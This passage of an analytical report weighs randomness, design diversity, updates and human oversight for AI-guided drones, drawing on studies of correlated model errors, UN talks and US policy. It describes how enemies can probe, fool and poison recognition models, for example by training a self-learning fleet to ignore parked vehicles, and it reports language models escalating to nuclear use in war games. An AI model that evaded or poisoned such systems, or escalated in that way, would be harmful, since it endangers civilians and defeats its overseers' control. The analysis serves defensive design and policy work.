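Designers could also randomise how a weapon recognises its targets. Sethi and colleagues review several early attempts to do this for classifiers, which are programs, such as spam filters, that sort inputs into categories. One proposal was to have the classifier sometimes label borderline cases at random. A classifier that does this is harder to evade but makes more mistakes when nobody is attacking it.

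Other researchers trained several classifiers on different features of the data and chose one at random for each input. Giving each classifier an equal chance protected better against an active attacker than the other selection methods they tried. Another team found that choosing from a widely varied set of classifiers made a system harder to copy and reduced its accuracy only slightly.

Sethi and colleagues argue that these defences are short-sighted because they treat security as delaying the first successful attack. An attacker who keeps probing a randomised classifier can still learn a great deal about what it accepts, then produce attacks that look like legitimate inputs. The owner will find these attacks hard to detect and retrain against. They would rather hide some informative features from attackers so that later attacks stand out, even if that makes the first evasion easier. Their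 argument is strongest for online services that anyone can probe. An enemy who only meets drones in combat gets far fewer tries, but one who has captured a working drone is in much the same position as someone attacking a spam filter.

An enemy that captures a drone can also test tricks on it repeatedly to measure how often each one works despite the randomness. With 1,000 trials of a trick, the enemy can estimate a 10% success rate to within about two percentage points. It can then keep the tricks that work most often, without having to predict any individual random choice.

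Choosing a new model for every camera frame can also make a drone easier to fool with decoys. A drone might carry five models, pick one at random for each of 30 frames a second, and attack as soon as any frame looks like a target. A disguise that fools only one of the models would have almost no chance of hiding a tank for a full second, but a decoy that fools only one would draw an attack within a second 99.9% of the time. The designers could defeat both tricks by requiring most of the frames to agree. But the drone's decision would then amount to a vote among five fixed models, and an enemy could look for a trick that fools three of them.

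Randomised smoothing uses noise without relying on secrecy. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has a probability p of more than one half, no change to the picture smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. A share p of the bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the picture's pixel values.

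This guarantee holds even if the enemy knows everything about the program, but it covers only small changes to the picture. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it covers changes up to about 0.64. Turning one pixel of a colour picture from black to white is a change of 1.73. Smoothing can therefore protect a drone against faint alterations spread across a whole picture, but the guarantee doesn't cover stripes painted on a truck.

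## Could varied designs, frequent updates or human operators protect them instead?

Varied designs limit how much of a fleet one trick can defeat, frequent updates limit how long the trick keeps working, and human operators can notice that something is wrong and stop the weapons. These measures help less than one might expect, because separate designs often share flaws, updates don't always remove them, and different operators tend to react in similar ways.

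### Variety inside a weapon and across a fleet

Designers can vary the software within each weapon or across a fleet. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the weapon acts on the answer most of the programs give. The equivalent for trained models is an ensemble, a group of networks whose answers the weapon combines. In a mixed fleet, each weapon runs a single design, but not all weapons run the same one.

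Combining several models in an ensemble can make each weapon more accurate, but if every drone carries the same ensemble, the fleet is still uniform. A mixed fleet doesn't make any single drone harder to fool, but it limits how many drones one trick can fool. If a military divides its drones equally among four designs with no weaknesses in common, a trick that works on one design works on only a quarter of the fleet.

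### Separate programs that fail together

The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently used missile-defence software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write a program that reads simulated radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone from the same specification. Each of their 27 programs passed 200 acceptance tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran them all on the same million random inputs.

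Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from both universities shared faults, so the overlap didn't come from one set of lecturers. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees.

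About half of the faults involved two or more programs. This may be because testing catches the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If so, the flaws that survive a weapon's tests are the ones most likely to appear in several designs.

Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than theory predicts, and suggested not using it in crucial systems, where a failure could endanger lives, until more evidence was available. They added that their result doesn't mean the method never works, and the benefit in their tests was large. No more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any of the million tests, so a majority vote among all of them would have been right every time. In a fleet divided equally among the 27 programs, the worst test input would have defeated about 30% of the weapons. An enemy who searched deliberately could probably find a worse input than random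 testing did.

Programs that check each other also need a rule for disagreements. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 system in which two programs control parts of the wings and disconnect if their results differ too much, and a Swedish railway system that turns the signals red when its programs disagree. A weapon could similarly hold its fire. If an enemy has a 10% chance of fooling each of two independent programs into attacking a wrong target, it fools both only 1% of the time. But to prevent a justified attack, it needs to fool only one of them, and with the same 10% chance against each, it succeeds 19% of the time.

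### Programs written by AI

Writing N versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This was a major obstacle to N-version programming and kept it mostly within safety-critical engineering, but AI has made extra versions cheap.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Using 23 models and three programming languages, the agents produced 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many made the same geometric mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. More than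 half of the pairs of faulty programs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because one bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and two better programs could easily outvote it. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each.

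Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a much wider range of tasks, with 224 problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. The programs' failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, so varied designs would probably protect less against an enemy who looks for unusual cases.

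Nogueira and colleagues also asked the models for unconventional solutions, but this barely affected the shared failures. This is evidence against the suggestion in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that telling AI systems to vary their work might be enough.

### Shared errors among trained models

Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models. In one set of 71, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google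 model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may achieve little. If two models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is:

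p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In their tests, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading their judgements, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

Suppose two recognition models each mistake a decoy for a tank 10% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong 4.2% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that rate to 3.3%, while cutting each model's error rate to 7% at the original correlation reduces it to 2.8%. An owner with a limited budget may therefore gain more from better models than from more varied ones.

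Adding more models soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, they are equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. The correlation in the main test was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could exceed 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026), a study of 67 models, found that in some subjects all the models fail at once 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlation between pairs of models would suggest.

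These experiments used text and computer code, not pictures of vehicles, and nobody was trying to fool the models. Companies that make recognition models for weapons may have even more training data in common, since footage of a particular enemy's vehicles is scarce, or they may have less if each company keeps its footage secret. Ghanem recommends measuring how often two systems fail together, and measuring again whenever either changes, because buying from different vendors is weak evidence that the systems have different flaws.

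### The price of variety

Variety costs less per drone in a larger fleet. Suppose drones cost $1,500 each and every additional recognition model costs $2 million to train and test. Nine extra models add $360 to the cost of each drone in a fleet of 50,000, but $18,000 in a fleet of 1,000. If a search for a trick costs $5 million, as assumed earlier, and the models share no weaknesses, an enemy would have to spend $50 million to beat all ten. In the larger fleet, that raises the enemy's cost from $100 to $1,000 per drone.

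Different airframes, batteries and radios would add much more to the owner's costs, because factories would lose economies of scale and repair crews would need more parts and training. Ukraine's decentralised purchasing produced new equipment quickly, but by 2025 it had also created a "zoo of incompatible systems", according to The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025). A military could avoid much of this by installing different models on the same airframe. It would still have to test and certify each model, and engineers who found a flaw in one would have to check the other nine for it.

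### How often to update

Updates let an owner use one design for all its weapons and change the software before the enemy can use what the enemy has learned. Suppose the enemy always needs 20 days to find a counter (a trick that works against the current software), and every update makes that counter useless. If updates are T days apart, and T is more than 20, the enemy has a working counter for (T − 20)/T of the time. That is 78% of the time with updates every 90 days and 33% with updates every 30 days. If the owner updates at least every 20 days, the enemy never has a working counter.

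The last result is too optimistic, because enemies sometimes get lucky. Suppose the search takes 20 days on average but is equally likely to succeed on any given day. The share of time is then 1 − (20/T)(1 − e^(−T/20)):

| Days between updates | Search always takes 20 days | Search takes 20 days on average |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 78% | 78% |
| 30 | 33% | 48% |
| 15 | 0% | 30% |

An update may also leave the enemy's counter working. If half of all counters still work after each update and finding a new one always takes 20 days, the enemy has a working counter 67% of the time with updates every 30 days and 89% of the time with updates every 90 days.

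Delays in installing the update help the enemy too. Suppose the owner takes ten days to update all the drones at a steady pace, and the enemy begins studying the new version as soon as the first updated drone appears. With monthly updates, the average drone is then vulnerable 50% of the time instead of 33%. But if the enemy needs ten more days to build decoys and train its soldiers to use them, monthly updates that reach every drone at once leave it no time to benefit.

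### Adaptation in Ukraine

Reports from Ukraine suggest that both sides adapt within weeks or months. The Strategist reports that new battlefield technologies lasted about seven months before replacement in 2022, five or six in 2023, three or four in 2024, and four to six weeks by early 2025. If an enemy always needed 20 days to find a counter, replacing equipment every five weeks instead of every seven months would cut the share of time the counter works from about 90% to 43%. But equipment probably became obsolete faster partly because counters arrived faster. If the search time and the update interval shrink by the same proportion, the counter works for the same share of the time as before.

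An article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, gives a range of two weeks to three months for new drones and the defences against them. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* gives a pace towards the slower end of that range. If the owner updates its drones monthly, a counter that takes two weeks to find works 53% of the time, while one that takes three months never works. Neither source measures how long it takes to find a weakness in a drone's decision logic, so their figures are only a rough guide to the 20 days in the model.

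Some problems need more than new software. In the autumn of 2025, Russian vehicles began advancing under thick fog, which Ukraine's ordinary drone cameras couldn't see through. In response, Ukraine fitted many drones with thermal cameras. Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the month. CEPA credits the thermal cameras for the decline, although other changes at the front could have contributed. Ukraine also needed months to recover from faster Russian drones. It stopped only 50–60% of the jet-powered models at first and nearly 80% by December 2026, according to *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (Muchitsch, 2026).

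Peacetime militaries are much slower. CEPA puts the American development cycle at three or four years. If software changed only every three years, a counter that took 20 days to find would work for 98% of that period. American rules allow faster updates, but a large change to an autonomous weapon's algorithms can require another senior review. Even in wartime, a Ukrainian team waited nine months for approval of a mobile drone-repair workshop, although the team had written the certification criteria itself. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, argues for modernising tests and oversight without eliminating them, partly because soldiers won't use systems they don't trust.

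### Bad updates and false lessons

An update can fix a flaw across a whole uniform fleet, but a faulty update can disable the fleet, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. A staged rollout limits the damage but lets the enemy study the new version while most of the fleet still runs the old one. Testing on a range would expose the update to fewer hostile observers, though the range might not reproduce the conditions that make the update fail.

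Weapons that learn in the field could adapt without waiting for engineers, but the enemy would then control some of the data they learn from. Suppose a fleet retrains every week on its own footage and treats an object as harmless if nothing suspicious happens near it. An enemy could park armoured vehicles in a distinctive pattern and leave them idle until the model learned to ignore the pattern. If the manufacturer pooled the footage, every drone would learn to ignore it.

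Ghanem reviews experiments in which a handful of altered files led a code-writing model to make insecure suggestions, and the attack could even target a single project. Attacking a drone fleet this way would be harder, since the enemy would have to influence what the cameras record or how people label it. Human checks on new training data would help, as would tests against old examples that the enemy can't change, but both would slow the fleet's learning.

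### Are people less alike?

Scharre thinks that keeping humans involved protects against mass failure, because thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. The 1986 experiment weakens this claim, since eight students working alone wrote programs that failed on the same input. But it also supports the claim, because the other 19 programs got that input right, whereas identical copies of a faulty program would all have been wrong.

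Measurements on other tasks also suggest that people vary more than AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. By the formula for independent votes, a huge group of people with correlations in that range is worth about three to ten independent opinions, compared with about 1.3 for a huge group of models with a correlation of 0.77.

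In Kohli's tests, the human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes and the models 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison favours people because Kohli counted an answer as right if most of 100 human annotators chose it.

Armies deliberately reduce this variety. Drill teaches soldiers to react the same way under stress, and doctrine lets units that have never met work together. Clark (2023) told the US Congress that crewed ships and aircraft operate in standard formations and follow well-defined procedures. Tying drones to those predictable operations helps China's military, which studies how American forces are likely to fight and builds weapons to attack the weak points. Clark recommended combining different uncrewed systems in changing ways.

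Clark and Scharre can both be right, because a thousand pilots trained at the same school may all approach a target from the same direction yet disagree about whether a blurred shape is a tank. Differences between people therefore protect better against a misleading image than against an enemy who has read the training manual.

### People make poor random-number generators

People are also bad at being unpredictable on purpose. Volunteers asked by psychologists to invent a sequence of coin flips usually switch between heads and tails too often, because long runs don't look random to them. Suppose a drone pilot uses two routes equally often but switches routes on 60% of flights. An enemy who always expects a switch will be right 60% of the time.

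Professional athletes do much better. In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), the economists Mark Walker and John Wooders studied whether tennis players served to the left or the right. If a player mixes well, both directions should win equally often, since otherwise the player should use the better one more. The players' win rates were close to equal, but they switched direction too often for their serves to be random. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta's 2003 study of 1,417 football penalties found equal success rates across directions and no pattern an opponent could use to predict the next kick.

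Athletes have spent years playing one game and see the result of every choice within seconds, but a drone pilot may never learn whether a drone crashed because the enemy predicted its route, jammed its radio or got lucky. Economists disagree about whether athletes' skill at being unpredictable carries over even to simple card games in a laboratory. A pilot who needs a random route would do better to let a computer choose it.

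### War games with people and language models

War games allow a more direct comparison between people and AI, though the decisions are those of national leaders rather than individual drones. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then gave the same crisis to language models. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but differed significantly in some of the actions they chose and in how much force they used.

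The models were worst at reproducing the differences between people. When Lamparth and colleagues told them that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, the simulated players' decisions did not change significantly. The simulated players also agreed too easily in discussions. Asking one model to play a hundred officers is therefore a poor way to reproduce the variety in real officers' decisions.

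A language model doesn't always make the same decision, though. In later crisis simulations, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth found that models gave substantially different answers to the same situation, sometimes when only the wording changed. This variation makes a model hard for its owner to rely on, and an enemy who could influence the wording might be able to exploit it.

In early 2026 the political scientist Kenneth Payne had three newer models play one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more when it faced a deadline. An opponent who knew this could have gained by controlling the timetable. Payne's games had no human players, so they don't show whether people would have been less predictable. None of these experiments tested an opponent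 who had learned a player's habits beforehand.

### Jammed links and short deadlines

Differences in human judgment can't protect a weapon that has lost contact with its operator. The owner must decide in advance what the weapon will do if that happens. If it holds its fire, the enemy can stop an attack by jamming the link. If it continues without the operator, the enemy can jam the link and then try a trick that an operator might have caught.

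Guiding drones by cable avoids this choice. Russia was the first to use small attack drones guided through fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, according to *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025). But each drone still needs an operator and can fly only as far as its cable reaches, so the method is less suitable for an attack by thousands of drones.

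Faster weapons also leave people less time to think. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers ten kilometres in 200 seconds, and one flying at 500 covers it in 72. *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (Vivdych, 2026) describes how Russia's jet-powered drones are making the war a contest over reaction time. The problem gets worse when many drones need decisions at once. If an operator needs ten seconds to check a target and 100 drones each find one in the same minute, the owner needs 17 operators who do nothing else.

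Those operators must also judge targets for themselves. Ghanem points out that a person who sees the machine's classification first is no longer an independent check, and that people stop checking a system carefully when it is usually right. The Patriot operator who approved the attack on the British Tornado had accepted the software's mistaken classification. If 1,000 operators see the same wrong label, much of the variety that Scharre counts on disappears. Asking them to judge the picture before they see the label would preserve more of that variety, but it would take time they may not have.

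Ghanem suggests that people set limits beforehand for decisions that can't wait. Within those limits, software may act at once if its owner can undo the action in time. Any other action requires approval or is forbidden. A drone could therefore dodge, turn back or stop searching without permission, but it couldn't attack, because an explosion can't be undone.

A military that needs drones to attack without a link would have to relax that rule. It could still limit the area, the time and the number of shots, and those limits would hold even if the enemy fooled every drone. Operators could also compare results between raids and cancel the next launch if too many drones had failed in the same way. They wouldn't need a link to the drones in the air for this, but they would need some other way to find out what happened.

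## Can a weapon be unpredictable to the enemy and predictable to its user?

A weapon can be unpredictable to the enemy and predictable to its user in choices such as route and timing. The user can approve every option before launch and even work out the random choices in advance, while the enemy can only guess. Randomising the selection of targets is much harder, because chance could then decide whom the weapon kills.

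Soldiers and lawyers need to foresee what a weapon will do, but the weapon doesn't have to act the same way every time for them to do so. Being unpredictable to the enemy and predictable to the user seem contradictory partly because "predictable" can mean either foreseeable or repetitive.

### Why users want predictable weapons

Commanders have to fit weapons into a plan. If infantry are going to cross a field at six o'clock, the drones searching it must have finished by then. An officer who can't count on that will probably leave the drones behind, however well they confuse the enemy.

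In *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, a statement to UN talks, the ethicist Wendell Wallach (2016) calls a weapon predictable if it behaves as anticipated and achieves the intended result within the limits of the tasks it was designed for. He treats predictability as a matter of degree that can, in theory, be expressed as a probability. He warns that complex systems sometimes behave in ways that are hard or impossible to explain, so even a low-risk autonomous weapon will occasionally kill non-combatants or start a conflict.

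Wallach would prohibit autonomous weapons that can launch nuclear warheads, because risk depends on consequences as well as probability. He also considers it foolhardy to deploy weapons that can alter their own algorithms, and he recommends a broad prohibition with perhaps a few exceptions. But his main concern is behaviour that nobody anticipated, and a drone that picks among three approved routes with known odds arguably meets his definition of predictable.

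Before an attack, lawyers have to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and they can't do that without some idea of how the weapon will behave. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) therefore wants binding rules on predictability. In a working paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2026) supports a requirement that the functions a weapon uses to identify, select and engage targets be "adequately predictable and reliable". It argues that human control can't be meaningful without such requirements.

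The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly, and to restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature". That phrase covers a tank, but not a farmhouse that becomes a military objective only because soldiers are using it. A shorter list of permitted targets would make the weapon's behaviour easier for both lawyers and the enemy to predict.

Holland Michel adds that AI should do what people expect "for intelligible reasons". A random choice does not fit this standard well, since the only immediate reason a drone took route A is that a program produced a certain number. An officer could still explain why both routes were acceptable and why the odds favoured B. That explanation seems good enough when the program is choosing a route, but terrible when it is choosing a victim. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), a press release about Holland Michel's study,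 notes that people still disagree about what "predictable" means for an intelligent system and how to measure or enforce the right level of predictability.

Testers also have a practical reason to like uniform weapons, since what they learn from a few copies applies to the whole fleet.

### American policy

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires testing to give sufficient confidence that weapons function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". In the route game, a drone that always took route A would do exactly what its owner anticipated, but would get through only 20% of the time once the defender adapted. A programme manager could reasonably argue that the directive supports using some randomness, though it never mentions deliberate randomness and so neither requires nor forbids it.

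The directive sets limits that any random choice would have to stay within. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get input from an operator. A drone could vary its arrival time as long as every possible time fell inside that window. The directive also lists decoys and spoofing among the causes of failure, and states that minimising failures doesn't mean never engaging a target.

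Other provisions could increase the testing that randomness requires. After a weapon's initial operational tests, each new or revised "operating state" needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon can move between states may require new tests of the whole system. If the Pentagon treated each random option as an operating state, adding a fourth route would require more testing. Changing the odds among three approved routes might not, because the directive's definition covers which transitions are possible, not how often they happen.

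The directive may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. According to CSIS, this is the policy's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed in early September, but no updated version appears to be public.

The memorandum calls for military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but none of its definitions of these words requires a system to repeat its behaviour. It defines reliability, for example, as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. The memorandum is less consistent on uniformity. It criticises dependence on single vendors and calls for models from several, but it also says agencies should share models for the missions they have in common.

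Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon a week later to ask how it would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he credits the existing directive with ensuring that weapons are "suitably robust to adversarial manipulation". This is rather generous, because a test against adaptive enemies is limited by the skill of the people who play the enemy.

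### The UN negotiations

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. One of the group's drafts, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It would also have stopped states from keeping autonomous weapons they couldn't use lawfully, except the few they needed for training and developing countermeasures. The drafters evidently expected armies to practise defeating such weapons.

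The predictability requirement that the ICRC supports comes from the August 2026 draft and, as the ICRC describes it, applies to identifying, selecting and engaging targets. It would clearly cover a random choice of target, but probably not a random choice of route. In its description, the ICRC doesn't specify whether deliberate randomness, as opposed to a malfunction, would make a weapon inadequately predictable.

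The August wording may not match what states have accepted since. The group's chair told a United Nations meeting that the experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, judged that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, called the report heavily watered-down.

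The treaty's review conference in November then failed to start those negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia objected. The experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and states will decide afterwards whether it will be legally binding.

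Løvold, who favours a treaty, says that at about two in the morning the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The conference president and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted it.

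The delay does leave the experts time to write a more careful clause on predictability. Requiring a weapon to do the same thing every time would make it easier for an enemy to exploit. The experts could instead require that the user be able to foresee the range of things it might do and how likely each is.

### Randomness within fixed limits

An owner could meet most of these demands by randomising only among actions that people have already judged lawful and safe, keeping the rules for target selection fixed, and recording each random choice so investigators can replay events. Suppose a drone has three possible routes and two possible arrival times, and a commander and a lawyer have approved all six combinations. The enemy can't tell which combination the drone will use, and the commander doesn't need to know because even the worst of the six is acceptable.

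Fixed target rules leave any flaw in the drone's recognition model in place, but randomizing the rules is hard to defend. If the hypothetical drone's threshold for attacking varied at random between 0.50 and 0.70 instead of staying at 0.60, it would sometimes attack a tractor that scored 0.55. A lawyer could not approve that behavior by checking the fixed rule.

Designers could use randomness only to stop attacks, never to cause them. For example, the threshold could be 0.60 half the time and 0.80 the other half. The drone would then never attack anything that the fixed rule would spare. A trick that raised a civilian truck's score to 0.70 would work only half the time, although an enemy who could try it five times would still have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. A real tank scoring 0.70 would also escape half the time. That may be acceptable for a drone hunting near villages, but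 it would be a poor choice for a system that has to stop incoming missiles.

Approval can also go out of date. A road that was empty at launch may be full of refugees an hour later, so the drone has to check each option again and drop any that no longer qualify. An enemy can exploit this check by making options look unacceptable. If the enemy makes route A appear crowded with civilians, the drone has to take B, where the battery is, and its chance of getting through falls from 51% to 40%.

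### Letting the owner know the draw

An owner who chooses the seed for a drone's random numbers can know the results beforehand. Planners could generate a separate secret seed for each drone, calculate its choices, and show the commander the whole raid before launch. The commander could then predict every random choice without making the raid more predictable to the enemy.

Some options may close during the flight, so the seed could produce an order of preference, such as "B, then A, then turn back". The commander would then know what the drone would do in each case. This wouldn't work if the drone drew its random numbers from electrical noise in flight, because nobody could know them in advance.

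Advance knowledge has two drawbacks. A plan that exists for hours at headquarters can leak, unlike a choice the drone makes in its last ten minutes. A commander who sees the draws will also want to change some. Suppose the commander dislikes route A and rejects half the draws that produce it, ordering a new draw each time. The drones will then take A one time in eight instead of two times in nine. A defender who notices can guard B and hold the drones to 46%. Commanders should therefore reject a draw only for reasons the planners have already allowed for in the odds.

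### Unequal risks to civilians

Chance may shift danger from some civilians to others. Suppose that drones crash or drop debris along the way, and that this kills one civilian per 1,000 flights on route A and four on route B, which passes over more houses. Against a defender who has learned the owner's strategy, the results are:

| Strategy | Chance of getting through | Flights per successful attack | Civilian deaths per 1,000 successful attacks |
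|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 20% | 5 | 5 |
| Always B | 40% | 2.5 | 10 |
| A with probability 2/9 | 51% | 2 | 6.5 |

On every measure, randomising is better than always taking route B, because fewer failed flights mean less debris. Compared with always taking route A, the mixture saves about 3,000 drones over 1,000 successful attacks, worth $4.6 million at $1,500 each, but kills one or two more civilians. The laws of war require attackers to take feasible precautions, so even if each route would be lawful were it the only one, a lawyer would have to ask whether using more drones on route A to spare civilians is feasible.

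The objection is much weaker when the options carry about equal risks to civilians. Choosing at random between two routes splits the danger between two villages instead of putting it all on the same one every night, which seems fairer if anything. An owner could therefore leave out of the list any option that is clearly riskier for civilians than the others, even if this makes the weapon easier to predict.

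### A hundred approved choices at once

A commander may approve every option and still be surprised by how the drones' choices combine. Suppose 100 drones each pick one of ten approved corridors with equal odds. Each corridor gets ten drones on average, but in about one raid in 50, some corridor gets 20 or more, and the people living under it face at least twice the danger the commander expected.

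Sending exactly ten drones down each corridor would prevent this, but it would also give the enemy information. A high cap, such as 19 drones per corridor, works better. It changes nothing in 49 out of 50 raids, so the enemy learns very little from it.

But drones that choose separately in flight can't enforce the cap without communicating, and jamming may prevent that. If planners make the draws before launch, they can apply the cap themselves and check for problems that a simple cap wouldn't catch, such as two groups of drones crossing the same point at the same moment. This is a strong argument for drawing early when the raid is large and the enemy has little chance of learning the plan.

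If the random draws are made in advance, a commander can know which way each drone will go, but not what it will see there or how the enemy will respond. A commander who has watched a perfect simulation of a raid may therefore trust the plan too much.

### Records that the enemy might capture

A record helps investigators tell whether a bad outcome came from chance or from a design flaw. To replay a drone's decisions, they need the software version, the seed and everything the sensors picked up. The version and seed can be kept at base, and a 128-bit seed takes up only 16 bytes. Camera footage takes up far more space and is often destroyed with the drone unless the drone transmits it first. Random choices therefore make an attack almost no harder to investigate, including one that an enemy provoked.

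Directive 3000.09 already calls for technology that is "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". It doesn't require a weapon to record its random choices, but a randomised weapon that didn't would be hard to audit.

An enemy who captures such a record could use 200 recorded choices to estimate the 2/9 probability to within about six percentage points, but this does no harm if the owner is using the best mixture. A captured seed is more dangerous, so the drone should carry only its calculated choices and delete each one after using it. It can also encrypt its record with a key that can't decrypt it, and the owner can keep the decryption key at base.

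A government accused of a war crime could also invent a seed that suits its story. It could make such a lie difficult by giving a neutral body a digital fingerprint of every seed before launch, so that anyone could check a seed revealed later against its fingerprint. Few militaries would volunteer for this, and a match would prove that the random choices were genuine but wouldn't authenticate the footage.

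### Testing the rare options

Randomness increases the amount of testing required because each option needs enough tests of its own. Suppose a weapon completes 3,000 test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3,000. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of runs without a failure approximates this upper limit.

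Now suppose that the weapon takes one of its options in only 5% of runs. The testers have tried that option about 150 times, and for all they know it fails up to 2% of the time. Combinations get even less testing. A weapon that makes four choices in a row, each among three equally likely options, has 81 possible sequences:

| What the testers are assessing | Clean runs | Highest failure rate consistent with them |
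|---|---|---|
| The weapon overall | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| An option it takes 5% of the time | 150 | 2% |
| One of 81 equally likely sequences | 37 | 8% |

The weak result for a rare option may not matter to an owner who cares only about the average mission, because the overall figure of 0.1% already includes that option. But it matters a great deal if the enemy can block the common options, because the weapon would then take the rare one every time, and the testers could vouch for that option only to within 2%.

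Testers need fewer runs if they choose the weapon's option themselves instead of letting it choose at random. If a weapon takes one route 95% of the time and another 5%, testers would need about 60,000 random runs to try the rare route 3,000 times. Assigning 3,000 runs to each route takes 6,000. For the 81 sequences, the same standard requires 243,000 runs. If engineers can show that the four choices don't affect one another, 9,000 are enough, because each run then tests one option at each of the four stages. An owner who wants randomness without a huge amount of testing should therefore prefer a few options that don't interact.

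A large uniform fleet can spread these costs over many drones. At a hypothetical $500 per flight, 3,000 flights cost $1.5 million. Repeating them after every monthly update would cost $18 million a year, or $360 per drone in a fleet of 50,000. Wallach argues that no military could afford to keep retesting systems that it continually upgrades, but Wallach means exhaustive testing, which would take far more than 3,000 flights. If 3,000 are enough, the argument looks too pessimistic.

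Such tests fall especially short against an enemy. The 0.1% figure holds only if conditions arise about as often in war as they did in testing, and an enemy who has found a trick will use it every time. KataGo would probably have won 3,000 straight games against ordinary players in 2021, before researchers trained an attacker against it. To meet the directive's standard on adaptive adversaries, testers would have to let some opponents study the weapon first.
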